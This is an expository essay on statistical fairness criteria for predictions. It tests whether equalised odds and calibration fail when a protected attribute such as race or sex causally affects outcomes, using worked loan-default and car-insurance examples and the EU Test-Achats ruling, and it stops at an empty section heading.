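# Equalised odds and calibration when the protected attribute affects the outcome

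## The two criteria and the causal terms needed to question them

Banks, courts, hospitals and universities use statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, and who gets extra medical care or a place to study. Researchers have proposed mathematical tests of whether such a prediction treats groups, for instance men and women, fairly. Two of the best known are equalised odds and calibration, which both compare the prediction with the actual outcome. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) objected that race or sex may itself affect the outcome. If prejudice keeps some people out of work and they default on loans for that reason, a prediction that matches the record of defaults reproduces the effects of that prejudice, and it can pass either test.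 Both papers proposed aiming instead at the "fair components" of the outcome, the sources of variation that race or sex does not affect. Are they right, and for which predictions?

### Three statistical criteria

The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that must not be a basis for treating people unfairly. The outcome, Y, is what the system is meant to predict, such as default on a loan. The prediction, Ŷ, is the system's output, either a score or a yes/no label. In the examples below, A and Y take only the values 0 and 1. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

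Equalised odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Among people with the same outcome, the prediction must have the same distribution in every group: Ŷ is independent of A given Y. For a yes/no label this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

For y = 0, the equation requires equal false positive rates, meaning the share wrongly flagged among those for whom the outcome did not occur. For y = 1, it requires equal true positive rates and therefore equal false negative rates.

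Calibration swaps the places of Y and Ŷ. Among people with the same prediction, the outcome must be equally frequent in every group, so that Y is independent of A given Ŷ:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = s) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = s) for every value s of the prediction.

Many authors also require the score to match the proportion of people in each group with that score who have Y = 1. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 people in a group with a score of 0.6, about 60 should have Y = 1. Terminology varies. Some authors write "predictive parity" for calibration of a yes/no label, and Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use "separation" and "sufficiency" for the general forms of equalised odds and calibration.

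Demographic parity requires the prediction to have the same distribution in every group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). This requirement does not depend on the outcome or its base rates.

The following invented table has two groups of 100 borrowers each. In group 1 (A = 1) 50 borrowers default, compared with 20 in group 0 (A = 0). Two labels flag people as likely defaulters.

| Label | Group | Flagged, defaulted | Flagged, repaid | Not flagged, defaulted | Not flagged, repaid |
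|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-error label | A = 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal-error label | A = 0 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Calibrated label | A = 1 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| Calibrated label | A = 0 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 77 |

The equal-error label satisfies equalised odds. It catches 80 per cent of defaulters in each group (40 of 50 in group 1, 16 of 20 in group 0) and wrongly flags 20 per cent of repayers in each (10 of 50, 16 of 80). But 80 per cent of the people it flags in group 1 default, compared with 50 per cent in group 0, so a flag implies a different risk of default in each group. With the calibrated label, 75 per cent of flagged people and 12.5 per cent of unflagged people default in both groups, but the label wrongly flags 30 per cent of repayers in group 1 and under 4 per cent in group 0. Neither label satisfies demographic parity, since each flags a larger share of group 1.

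One argument for equalised odds is fairness to people who repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that if people without the outcome score higher in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This argument is strongest when a false positive deprives someone of their liberty, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly ties equal false positive rates to detention decisions. Hardt and colleagues add that equalised odds gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better data. A model that works well only for the majority fails the criterion, so the burden of poor prediction shifts to the decision-maker.

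The argument for calibration is that whoever reads a score should not need to know a person's group to interpret it. If a judge knows that a score of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance of the outcome for one racial group and a 40 per cent chance for another, the judge has a reason to take race into account. Pleiss and colleagues call this consequence highly undesirable, though they concede that calibration does not stop a biased judge from treating equal scores unequally.

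Demographic parity has less support among these authors. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the acceptance rates match. They also object that where base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y, which in their view "can hardly be considered discriminatory". They favour equalised odds partly because it always admits the perfect prediction. Kusner and colleagues dispute the premise that a perfect prediction is not discriminatory.

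### Why the two criteria conflict

The two labels in the table each satisfy one criterion and fail the other, and no cleverer label would have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason from simple counting. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The correctly flagged make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group and the wrongly flagged a share (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of wrongly to correctly flagged people is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

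FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different p, their false positive rates must differ. For the calibrated label, p/(1 − p) is 1 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0, so equal predictive values make the error rates differ. The exception is a label with no false positives, which makes both sides of the equation zero. It still fails calibration among the people it does not flag, unless it also has no false negatives and is therefore perfect.

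Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for scores, using the stronger form of calibration. Their counterpart to equal error rates is that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people with Y = 0. All of this can hold together in two cases only: perfect prediction, or equal base rates. Pleiss and colleagues give a short geometric version. Let f be the average score among people with Y = 0, and m the average shortfall from 1 among people with Y = 1. In a calibrated group the overall average score equals the base rate p, so p = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which simplifies to

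m = [(1 − p)/p] × f.

This is the line m = f for a base rate of 50 per cent and m = 4f for a base rate of 20 per cent. Equalised odds requires the same pair (f, m) in both groups. Two lines of different slope through the origin meet only at the origin, where both kinds of error are zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on lists of fairness criteria, reports later extensions showing that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. The original result became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting rearrest, in which critics relied on one of the two criteria and defenders on the other.

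An impossibility theorem shows that one must choose between criteria, but not which to choose. The criteria themselves offer little guidance, because all three depend only on how often each combination of A, Y and Ŷ occurs. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". They proved that two situations can produce identical frequencies even when the variables depend on one another in different ways and people might judge the situations differently. Kusner and colleagues therefore added a description of which variables affect which.

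### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. In the graph A → X → Y, X is an exam mark and Y is whether a student finishes a course. A is an ancestor of Y, and Y is a descendant of A (or lies downstream of it), because a chain of arrows leads from A to Y. A causal graph has no loops, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

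The graph shows which variables affect which others, and structural equations specify how. Each observed variable is a function of its direct causes and of background variables, usually written U, which are the relevant factors that the observed variables do not cause. For the exam, the equation might be X = f(A, U), where U represents preparation and talent. Kusner and colleagues take this framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

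The equations make it possible to distinguish observing A from intervening on it. Intervening on A means replacing the equation that determines A with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The result can differ from a comparison of people who have A = 1 with people who have A = 0. If a third variable influences both A and Y, the groups will differ in Y even if A has no effect on it. Kusner and colleagues assume that no such common cause exists for demographic attributes. Under that assumption, a difference in base rates reflects an effect of A.

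Some scholars doubt that race or sex can be a cause, since nobody can assign it. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing A" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which can be made separately. For example, experimenters randomise the names on job applications.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened to one particular person, such as the mark a student would have received had they belonged to the other group. Suppose X = A + U, so that members of group 1 get one extra point for reasons unrelated to preparation, and a student in group 1 has a mark of 5. Calculating this student's counterfactual mark takes three steps.

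1. Infer the background variables from what is known about the person (Pearl's term is abduction). From 5 = 1 + U it follows that U = 4.
2. Change the attribute (action). Set A to 0 and keep U at 4.
3. Recompute (prediction). The mark is now X = 0 + 4 = 4.

Often the evidence does not determine U, and the first step then gives a probability for each possible value. Let U be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the record show only whether a student passed, which requires A + U to be at least 2. A student in group 1 who passed must have U = 1 or U = 2, each with probability one half. In group 0 only U = 2 is enough to pass, so this student would have passed with probability one half. If we knew nothing about the student, that probability would be one third. The first step raises it to one half by using the student's actual pass to rule out U = 0.

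### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if the prediction for a person would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. Write Ŷ(a, U) for the prediction that results when A is set to a and the background variables stay as they are. The definition requires, for a person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a),

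for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person, and only the value assigned to A differs.

For the student with a mark of 5, the predictor Ŷ = 2X gives 10, but would have given 8 had the student been in group 0. It is unfair by this definition even though A is not an input. The predictor Ŷ = 2U gives 8 in both cases and is fair. For a second student, who is in group 0 and also has a mark of 5, U = 5 and the fair prediction is 10. Two students with the same mark thus get different predictions, and anyone who thinks equal marks deserve equal treatment will object. Kusner and colleagues reply that the two are different people with different background variables, and that the definition compares each student only with the same student under another value of A.

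Their first lemma gives the simplest way to satisfy the definition. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps. Let W be such a variable. U is inferred from the actual facts only, so the inference is the same for every counterfactual value of A. Changing A affects only its descendants, so recomputing returns the same W, and any function of W is also unchanged. Background variables are not descendants of A, so 2U satisfies the definition.

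The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a fair predictor can use descendants of A if their dependence on A cancels out. For example, the predictor 2(X − A) uses both the mark X and the attribute A, but it equals 2U, so it is fair. Dropping A from the formula would leave 2X, which is unfair.

In practice, race or sex influences most recorded features of a person. If it influences all of them, as *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, the lemma leaves no observed features to use. The predictor must then rely on background variables, and inferring those requires equations that data cannot fully confirm. Suppose a yes/no feature X is determined by an equation that may involve A and a fair coin U, all coded 0 or 1. One possible equation is X = U, in which A has no effect. Another, an example from Loftus and colleagues, sets X to A if the coin shows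 1 and to 1 − A if it shows 0. Under either equation, half of each group has X = 1, and an experimenter who could assign A at random would find the same. Yet a predictor that copies X is fair to everyone under the first equation, while under the second every person would have received the opposite prediction had they been in the other group. Kusner and colleagues accept this limitation and treat any such model as a conjecture, open to revision when someone measures the hidden variables.

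## Loan default: the argument against both criteria

Kusner and colleagues argue from the example of a bank that predicts whether a client will default on a loan. In their simplest graph, an arrow runs directly from race or sex to default, A → Y. A more detailed graph places employment between the two. Employment affects the chance of default, and it depends on a person's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. An unprejudiced employer hires qualified applicants from either group, but a prejudiced employer hires them only from the favoured group.

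Suppose a prejudiced employer turns away a qualified woman, who then has no income and defaults on her loan. An equally qualified man would have got the job and, if the wages were enough, repaid the loan. The bank correctly records that she defaulted. The complaint is about how the default came about, in a world that "punishes individuals in a way that is out of their control".

The two papers draw different conclusions from cases like hers. Kusner and colleagues say that calibration and equal true positive rates (one half of equalised odds) "may be insufficient" when the outcome is associated with A. A year later, Loftus and colleagues went further, arguing that if A is an ancestor of Y, "we should not try to reproduce Y", because Y itself is biased. On this view, equalised odds and calibration may not be desirable, since the model should instead predict the fair components of Y.

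### The argument in steps

Neither paper numbers its premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. The perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y, satisfies both equalised odds and calibration.
2. If A affects Y, the prediction Ŷ = Y is not counterfactually fair.
3. Any effect of A on Y is unfair, and a prediction should not reproduce it.
4. Weak conclusion: a prediction can satisfy both criteria and still reproduce unfairness, so satisfying them is not enough.
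5. Strong conclusion: where A affects Y, a predictor should aim at the fair components of Y, and should not aim at equalised odds or calibration.

The perfect prediction passes both tests trivially. Anyone who knows Y also knows Ŷ, so group membership adds nothing, and the same holds in the other direction. It fails counterfactual fairness because of people like the woman above, who would have repaid had she been a man. (An arrow from A towards Y is not quite enough for this, since the effects along two chains of arrows could in principle cancel exactly.)

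For calibration, the weak conclusion holds even when prediction is imperfect, as every bank's is. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, prove that a score equal to the true probability of the outcome, given the attribute and the other features, is always calibrated. If everyone with a score of 0.3 has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting given all that the bank knows about them, including their group, then 30 per cent of the people with that score default in each group. For scores that are only nearly optimal, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that, under reasonable conditions, a score can depart from calibration only to the extent that it predicts worse than the best possible score.

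A bank that cares only about accuracy will therefore tend to end up with a calibrated score. Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness, and Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt advise relying on it only where ordinary machine learning would be acceptable anyway. Plečko and Bareinboim's proof assumes that the inputs include the protected attribute, or that the other inputs already contain everything the attribute reveals about the outcome. If a lender leaves race out of the model, the same score can correspond to different risks for different races.

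Equalised odds does not come free in this way. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that the closer a score comes to the best possible accuracy, the more strongly it violates this criterion, so a bank has to pursue equalised odds on purpose. Yet a label that satisfies it still passes on part of whatever separates the groups. Suppose the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f are the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then has a flag rate of pt + (1 − p)f, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

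difference in flag rates = (t − f) × difference in base rates.

The equal-error label from the earlier table of 200 borrowers had t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. It flagged 50 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of the other. This 18-point difference is t − f, or 0.6, times the 30-point difference in default rates. A more accurate label turns more of the difference in defaults into a difference in refusals. If employers' prejudice produced the difference in defaults, it also produced the difference in refusals. The weak conclusion therefore also holds for imperfect predictions, provided that the effect in question is unfair.

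### Why a fair prediction can fail both criteria

The strong conclusion does not follow from the weak one. A bridge that passes a load test may still collapse in an earthquake, but that is no reason to give up load tests. Similarly, a bank that accepts the weak conclusion might ask for a score that is both counterfactually fair and calibrated. The argument still lacks a reason why the bank cannot have both.

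Kusner and colleagues give most of the argument against both criteria in passing. They propose predicting the part of Y that A does not cause. Under their assumptions this target is independent of A, and they remark that this makes the conflict between the older criteria irrelevant. They do not state that, if the base rates differ, a prediction independent of A must fail calibration, and must also fail equalised odds if it carries any information about a yes/no outcome.

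If a prediction is both independent of A and calibrated, the two groups must have the same base rate. A group's base rate is the average, over its members' scores, of the default rate at each score. Independence means that both groups have the same distribution of scores, and calibration means that they have the same default rate at each score, so the two averages are equal. Plečko and Bareinboim cite this as a known impossibility result, and Shah proves it in one line of symbols in lecture slides at the University of Toronto.

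For equalised odds, the formula above implies that t − f is zero when the flag rates are equal and the base rates are not. The label then flags defaulters and repayers at the same rate, so it predicts default no better than a coin toss. The same reasoning applies to scores, with "flagged" replaced by "has a score in a given range".

This second proof works only when the outcome has two values. Suppose borrowers can repay on time, repay late or default, with shares of 20, 60 and 20 per cent in one group and 40, 20 and 40 per cent in the other. A label that flags nobody who repays on time, half of those who repay late and everyone who defaults satisfies equalised odds. It also flags half of each group, because the second group's additional defaulters offset its smaller number of late payers. Calibration still fails, since the proof against it works for any number of outcomes.

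Suppose half of each group has fragile finances, for reasons unrelated to A, and the other half is secure. In group 0, 40 per cent of fragile borrowers and 10 per cent of secure borrowers default. In group 1, the rates are 60 and 20 per cent, because prejudiced employers are quicker to dismiss its members. The bank flags the fragile borrowers. Since A does not affect who is fragile, the flag is counterfactually fair.

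| Per 100 borrowers | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 20 | 30 |
| Flagged, repaid | 30 | 20 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 5 | 10 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 45 | 40 |
| Share flagged | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Default rate among the flagged | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Default rate among the unflagged | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The label fails every test of the two criteria. Repayers in group 0 could even complain that the bank wrongly flags 40 per cent of them but only 33 per cent of repayers in group 1. This gap arises because fragile people in group 1 lose their jobs more often, so fewer of them repay and count as wrongly flagged.

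The bank could remove the gap by flagging all the fragile members of group 1 and one in thirteen of its secure members, picked at random, while leaving one in 26 of the fragile members of group 0 unflagged. About 77 per cent of defaulters and 38 per cent of repayers in each group would then be flagged. The bank would achieve equalised odds by refusing loans to financially secure people because they belong to the group that employers mistreat. Any other repair that leaves the label better than chance must also flag a larger share of group 1 than of group 0.

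Calibration leads to a harsher result. With this information, the accurate calibrated score is 0.1 or 0.4 in group 0 and 0.2 or 0.6 in group 1. A bank that can afford at most one default in six loans would lend to half of group 0 and to nobody in group 1. If one grants that the extra risk in group 1 is an injustice that the bank must not pass on, the strong conclusion follows in this example: it is hard to see why the bank should pursue either criterion.

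### When counterfactual fairness brings independence from the attribute

The example was built to make the fair label independent of A, but Silva (2024) insists in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this does not hold in general. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, was answering Rosenblatt and Witter's (2023) claim that it is basically equivalent to demographic parity.

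Independence can fail because of an association that A does not cause. Suppose members of group 1 happen to live in a poorer region, which makes fragile finances more common among them, and A affects neither region nor finances. A predictor that uses fragility can then be counterfactually fair and still flag more of group 1. Kusner and colleagues assume that there are no such associations. Their definition also lets a predictor use a cause of A, such as the mother's race when only the applicant's own race is protected. They reply that anyone who finds this odd should protect the mother's race as well. Silva adds that the definition does not require this, because the choice of protected attributes is a value judgement that comes before the mathematics.

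Independence can also fail when the bank has to estimate the background variables. Kusner and colleagues then average over the values that fit the evidence. In the earlier exam example, U was 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a student passed if A + U was at least 2. The estimate of U is therefore 2 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail in group 0, but 1.5 for a pass and 0 for a fail in group 1. Although U has the same distribution in both groups, its estimates do not, and a cut-off of 1 would admit a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1. Versions of the definition that let A influence the prediction along paths judged fair drop independence by design.

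The proofs above do not apply in any of these cases, and a fair prediction may or may not conflict with calibration or equalised odds. The strong conclusion therefore depends on the causal model, not just on the definition of counterfactual fairness.

A bank also can't solve the problem by aiming directly for equal score distributions. Silva gives the example of standardising a feature within each group, so that a person's score measures only how far they are above or below their own group's average. The resulting scores are independent of A, but, as in the earlier coin example, no amount of data can show whether a particular person would have had the same standing in the other group.

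### Is every effect of the attribute unfair?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that any effect of A on default is unfair. Loftus and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that it seems unfair for people to have different outcomes because of things they could not control, such as their perceived race or place of birth. They connect this with luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that inequalities due to luck are unjust while those due to choice may not be. They also cite surveys in which most participants favoured redistribution to make outcomes fairer, and this preference depended on how much control people had over their outcomes.

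The appeal to control rules out too much. Few people choose to have fragile finances, which may result from illness or from having parents with little money. If lack of control makes an influence unfair, the flag in the worked example is unfair too, and a bank that applied the principle consistently could use almost nothing to predict default. Avoiding that conclusion requires a reason why race and sex matter more than other bad luck. The history of discrimination is an obvious reason, but it applies only to the effects that discrimination produces, and race and sex may have other effects.

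Suppose the members of a small religious community default less often because they lend each other money in a crisis. Religion is a protected attribute and it affects default, although nobody has treated anyone badly. Basic counterfactual fairness would still forbid the bank to take the lower risk into account. Some will agree, on the ground that no one should pay more for a loan because of their religion. That is a reasonable objection to the bank's use of religion, but it does not rest on any injustice in how the defaults arose, which was the reason given for rejecting Y as a target.

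Plečko and Bareinboim state exactly how the choice of criterion depends on this moral judgement. They borrow the legal notion of business necessity, under which a firm may rely on some factors associated with race or sex because they matter to the business. For each causal path from the attribute A, someone has to decide whether business necessity covers it. If it does, then along that path A should affect the prediction as much as it affects the actual outcome. Otherwise, A should not affect the prediction along that path. Accepting no path leads to demographic parity, and accepting all of them leads to calibration. Someone who rejects calibration for a loan score has therefore judged at least one path unfair, and that judgement cannot be derived from the causal graph.

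In the bank example the judgement is easy, because the effect runs through employers' prejudice, which hardly anyone would defend. It is harder to say why the bank should have to correct for it, since the bank did not turn the woman away from a job. Kusner and colleagues admit that it may sound unfair to make banks allocate loans at rates that do not match the chances of success. Loftus and colleagues answer that every decision is an intervention in the world, including the decision to use accurate scores without adjustment. They add that the case for fair predictions rests on the belief that such predictions will help to change how outcomes arise, and they make no formal claim to have shown this. Whether such loans help the people who get them is partly an empirical question.

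### The objection that the risk is real

Silva raises this objection to counterfactual fairness, though he supports it. He describes an entrepreneur from an ethnic minority who applies for a loan to open a business in a town where many customers will avoid it out of prejudice. A counterfactually fair prediction leaves out the effect of that prejudice, but the customers will still stay away. Silva asks, "Are we doing this applicant any favor, given that the risk is real?"

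Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, had already put a related worry into mathematical form. In their model a borrower who repays gains credit score and a borrower who defaults loses it, while people whom the bank refuses stay where they are. If ρ is the probability that a person repays, the expected change from getting a loan is

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ),

where c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the loss after default. Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan shows whether a lending policy raises or lowers the average score of a group. As a bank lends to more of a group, starting with its safest members, the average first rises and then falls, and it can end up below where it began.

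Liu and colleagues compare a bank that only maximises profit with banks that must also satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates. In their model, maximising profit alone never lowers a group's average score, as long as a loan that is profitable for the bank is also good for the borrower on average. They consider this assumption mild because a bank loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a borrower repays. Demographic parity can lower the disadvantaged group's average score, especially when the group is small, because the bank would then rather lend too freely to that group than cut back its profitable lending to the majority. Requiring equal true positive rates can have the same effect, and in other circumstances it leads the bank to lend the disadvantaged group less than it would if it only maximised profit. Simulations with American credit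 scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

The paper does not test counterfactual fairness. But a bank that applies one cut-off to a prediction independent of A lends to the same share of each group, as demographic parity requires, so the paper's warning applies to counterfactual fairness too. How serious the warning is depends on the size of the gains and losses from lending. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use the same credit data in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. In one of their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score, default subtracts 150, and the bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. These figures give the following results for the four kinds of borrower in the worked example.

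| Borrowers | Default rate | Bank's average result per loan (profit on a repaid loan = 1) | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, secure | 0.1 | +0.4 | +52.5 |
| Group 1, secure | 0.2 | −0.2 | +30 |
| Group 0, fragile | 0.4 | −1.4 | −15 |
| Group 1, fragile | 0.6 | −2.6 | −60 |

The bank breaks even when one borrower in six defaults, while borrowers break even, on average, when one in three does. Secure members of group 1 default at a rate between these two, so lending to them loses the bank money but benefits them on average. A bank that follows the accurate, calibrated score refuses them all, and group 0's average score then gains 26 points on group 1's. If the bank instead lends to everyone whom the fair label does not flag, group 0 gains only 11 points on group 1. Liu and colleagues themselves note that wrongly denied loans appear in their model as growing disparity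 between groups.

The real-risk objection is therefore weaker than it first looks, because a group's higher default rate does not show that a loan harms its members. With these figures, a loan lowers a borrower's expected score only when the risk of default exceeds one in three. If secure borrowers in group 1 defaulted at a rate of 40 per cent, the same fair label would lower their scores by 15 points on average, and the objection would succeed. Even when borrowers gain on average, some lose. Of the 50 secure borrowers in group 1, ten default and lose 150 points each, compared with five in group 0.

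This argument relies on assumed score changes, because credit records do not show how a loan would have affected someone who never got one. Liu and colleagues also point out that fairness constraints do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, because the constraints then push lending towards the level that correct estimates would have supported.

Valdrighi and colleagues test whether a fairer policy can also be better for the bank once borrowers' scores have changed and they apply again. They simulate 500,000 Black and white applicants and let the bank choose cut-offs that balance its losses against the refusal rate of the worse-off group. The fairer policy is often better for the bank too, because borrowers just below its cut-off cost it little and those who repay come back as better customers. When repayment raises a borrower's score by 75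 points, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, while leaving the one for white applicants unchanged, does at least as well for both sides as any policy that gives less weight to fairness. With a gain of 150 points the cut-off can fall to about 550, and with 37.5 points to about 620.

The results depended on how fairness was measured. When the bank aimed to equalise refusal rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from around 600 to as much as 700, and lost good customers in this larger group. Its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

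Another of their simulations shows that accuracy can be a misleading way to judge such policies. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that repayment doesn't raise an applicant's credit score and default still lowers it by 150 points, so scores can only fall. As the bank lends to more Black applicants, their chances of repaying get worse. Yet the bank's measured accuracy improves, because applicants with ruined credit are easy to refuse correctly the next time. The bank's lending made the outcome worse and therefore easier to predict, which gives some support to the suspicion of Y that started the argument.

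Silva's own reply to the objection is that a higher chance of failure does not make failure certain, and that the way losses are now divided can be changed. Refusing a loan protects a risky applicant only if the applicant would bear most of the cost of failure. Institutions could bear part of that cost, through government or charity funds or tax incentives for banks. Similarly, a university that admits students from a disadvantaged group to a demanding course could let those who struggle transfer quickly to another. Silva grants that none of this is easy, and that the main disputes are about how society is arranged rather than about technology.

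Silva also allows a lender to use a forecast of actual outcomes to screen out the extreme cases before ranking the remaining applicants by their counterfactually fair scores. This is sensible advice, but it narrows the strong conclusion. In the worked example, a guarantee fund could pay the bank 0.2 units for each of the 50 secure borrowers in group 1, ten units in total, and the bank would no longer lose by lending to them. Setting that payment, or noticing that a borrower's risk has passed one in three, requires knowing the actual default rate in each group. That rate can come from an accurate score calibrated in each group, but not from the fair label, which treats secure borrowers in both groups alike. A bank that follows Silva's advice would therefore still need calibration in the forecast that protects applicants, though it would stop seeking it in the score that ranks them.

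## Car insurance: no effect of the attribute, and an effect the law excludes

The case against equalised odds and calibration assumes that the protected attribute affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues also describe an example in which the attribute has no effect on the outcome. A car insurer wants to predict accident costs. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars charges some aggressive drivers more, but it also overcharges this group because its members more often drive red cars.

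### The red car in a linear model

The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y, where A is race, X is the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is accident costs. Let

X = A + U and Y = U + noise.

Half of the drivers have A = 1 and half have A = −1, so A has mean 0 and variance 1. U also has mean 0 and variance 1, and A, U and the noise are independent of one another. Costs are measured from the average, so a negative cost means a safer driver than average.

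An insurer that ignores race fits a straight line to Y using X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y, which is 1, divided by the variance of X, which is 2. The prediction is therefore

Ŷ = X/2 = (A + U)/2.

Two drivers of average aggressiveness (U = 0), one from each group, both have expected costs of 0, but the insurer predicts 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. If the insurer uses both X and A, the regression gives them coefficients of 1 and −1, so the prediction becomes X − A = U. Kusner and colleagues prove that this cancellation works in any linear model with this graph. The insurer has to use race in the formula to remove its influence on the price.

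The prediction Ŷ = U satisfies both equalised odds and calibration. It depends only on U, and Y depends only on U and the noise, so each combination of Ŷ and Y is equally common in both groups. The faulty price, based on X alone, violates both criteria. At equal accident costs, it is higher by 1 on average for the group that likes red cars, and at equal prices that group's costs are lower by 2. The argument against the two criteria does not apply here, because race has no effect on the recorded accidents that a prediction could reproduce.

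Fairness and the two criteria agree only if there is no other association between A and Y. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a protected attribute has no effect on claims but happens to be correlated with two risk factors among one company's customers. The first factor determines a customer's average claim, and the second how widely claims vary around it. The obvious price is the average claim, and the protected attribute adds nothing to it. Yet this price fails demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration.

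Calibration fails only mildly, because the average claim at each price is the same whatever the attribute. Only the spread differs, so an insurer that checked averages would find nothing wrong. The other two failures matter more. Under demographic parity, the company could not use the first risk factor, while a competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could. Lindholm and colleagues raise much the same objection to equalised odds. The mix of customers, rather than a bias in the outcome, can therefore make equalised odds a poor target for insurers even when the attribute affects nothing.

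### Sex and the Test-Achats ruling

Sex is a harder case than race in the red car example, because men and women do differ in how much they cost insurers. According to Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018), differences in accident and mortality risk explained the different prices that men and women paid for car insurance, life insurance and annuities in a range of EU countries. Young men's higher crash rate need not result from any wrong done to men. If calibration by sex is the wrong target here, the reason must differ from the one that applied to the woman whom a prejudiced employer turned away.

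EU law provides a different kind of reason. Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, barred insurers from charging individuals different premiums based on sex in new contracts. Article 5(2) let member states make an exception where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported the difference. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law. *Injustice by generalization*, a commentary on the case, reports that the men paid more for life insurance than women of the same age.

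In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats*, declared the exception in Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012. The Council of the EU had argued that men and women with different levels of risk may not be in comparable situations, so charging them differently is not unequal treatment. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure. The purpose of this directive was unisex premiums, and its preamble called departures from that rule "exemptions", so the directive was based on the premise that men and women were comparable. An exemption with no end date worked against that purpose and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between men and women.

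The Court held the legislature to a goal that the legislature had chosen. It did not find that the statistics were wrong or that the difference in risk was itself an injustice. A writer in the Solicitors Journal called the reasoning "meagre and inadequate", and it leaves the moral question open, because the Court gave no reason beyond the directive for treating men and women as comparable for insurance purposes. The legal result is firmer because the Court relied on the Charter, which ranks above directives. The EU legislature therefore could not simply enact the same open-ended exception again.

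The ruling also left insurers free to use other factors that differ between the sexes. European Commission guidelines, quoted in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014), permit such factors "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". Insurers could therefore use engine power but not shoe size, which predicts accidents only by revealing a driver's sex. In *Test Achats*, the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that using shoe size as a proxy would be unlawful. The firm thought occupation was a riskier factor for insurers to use, because if builders crash more often and pay more, the higher price falls mainly on men and could amount to indirect discrimination.

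### What happened to premiums

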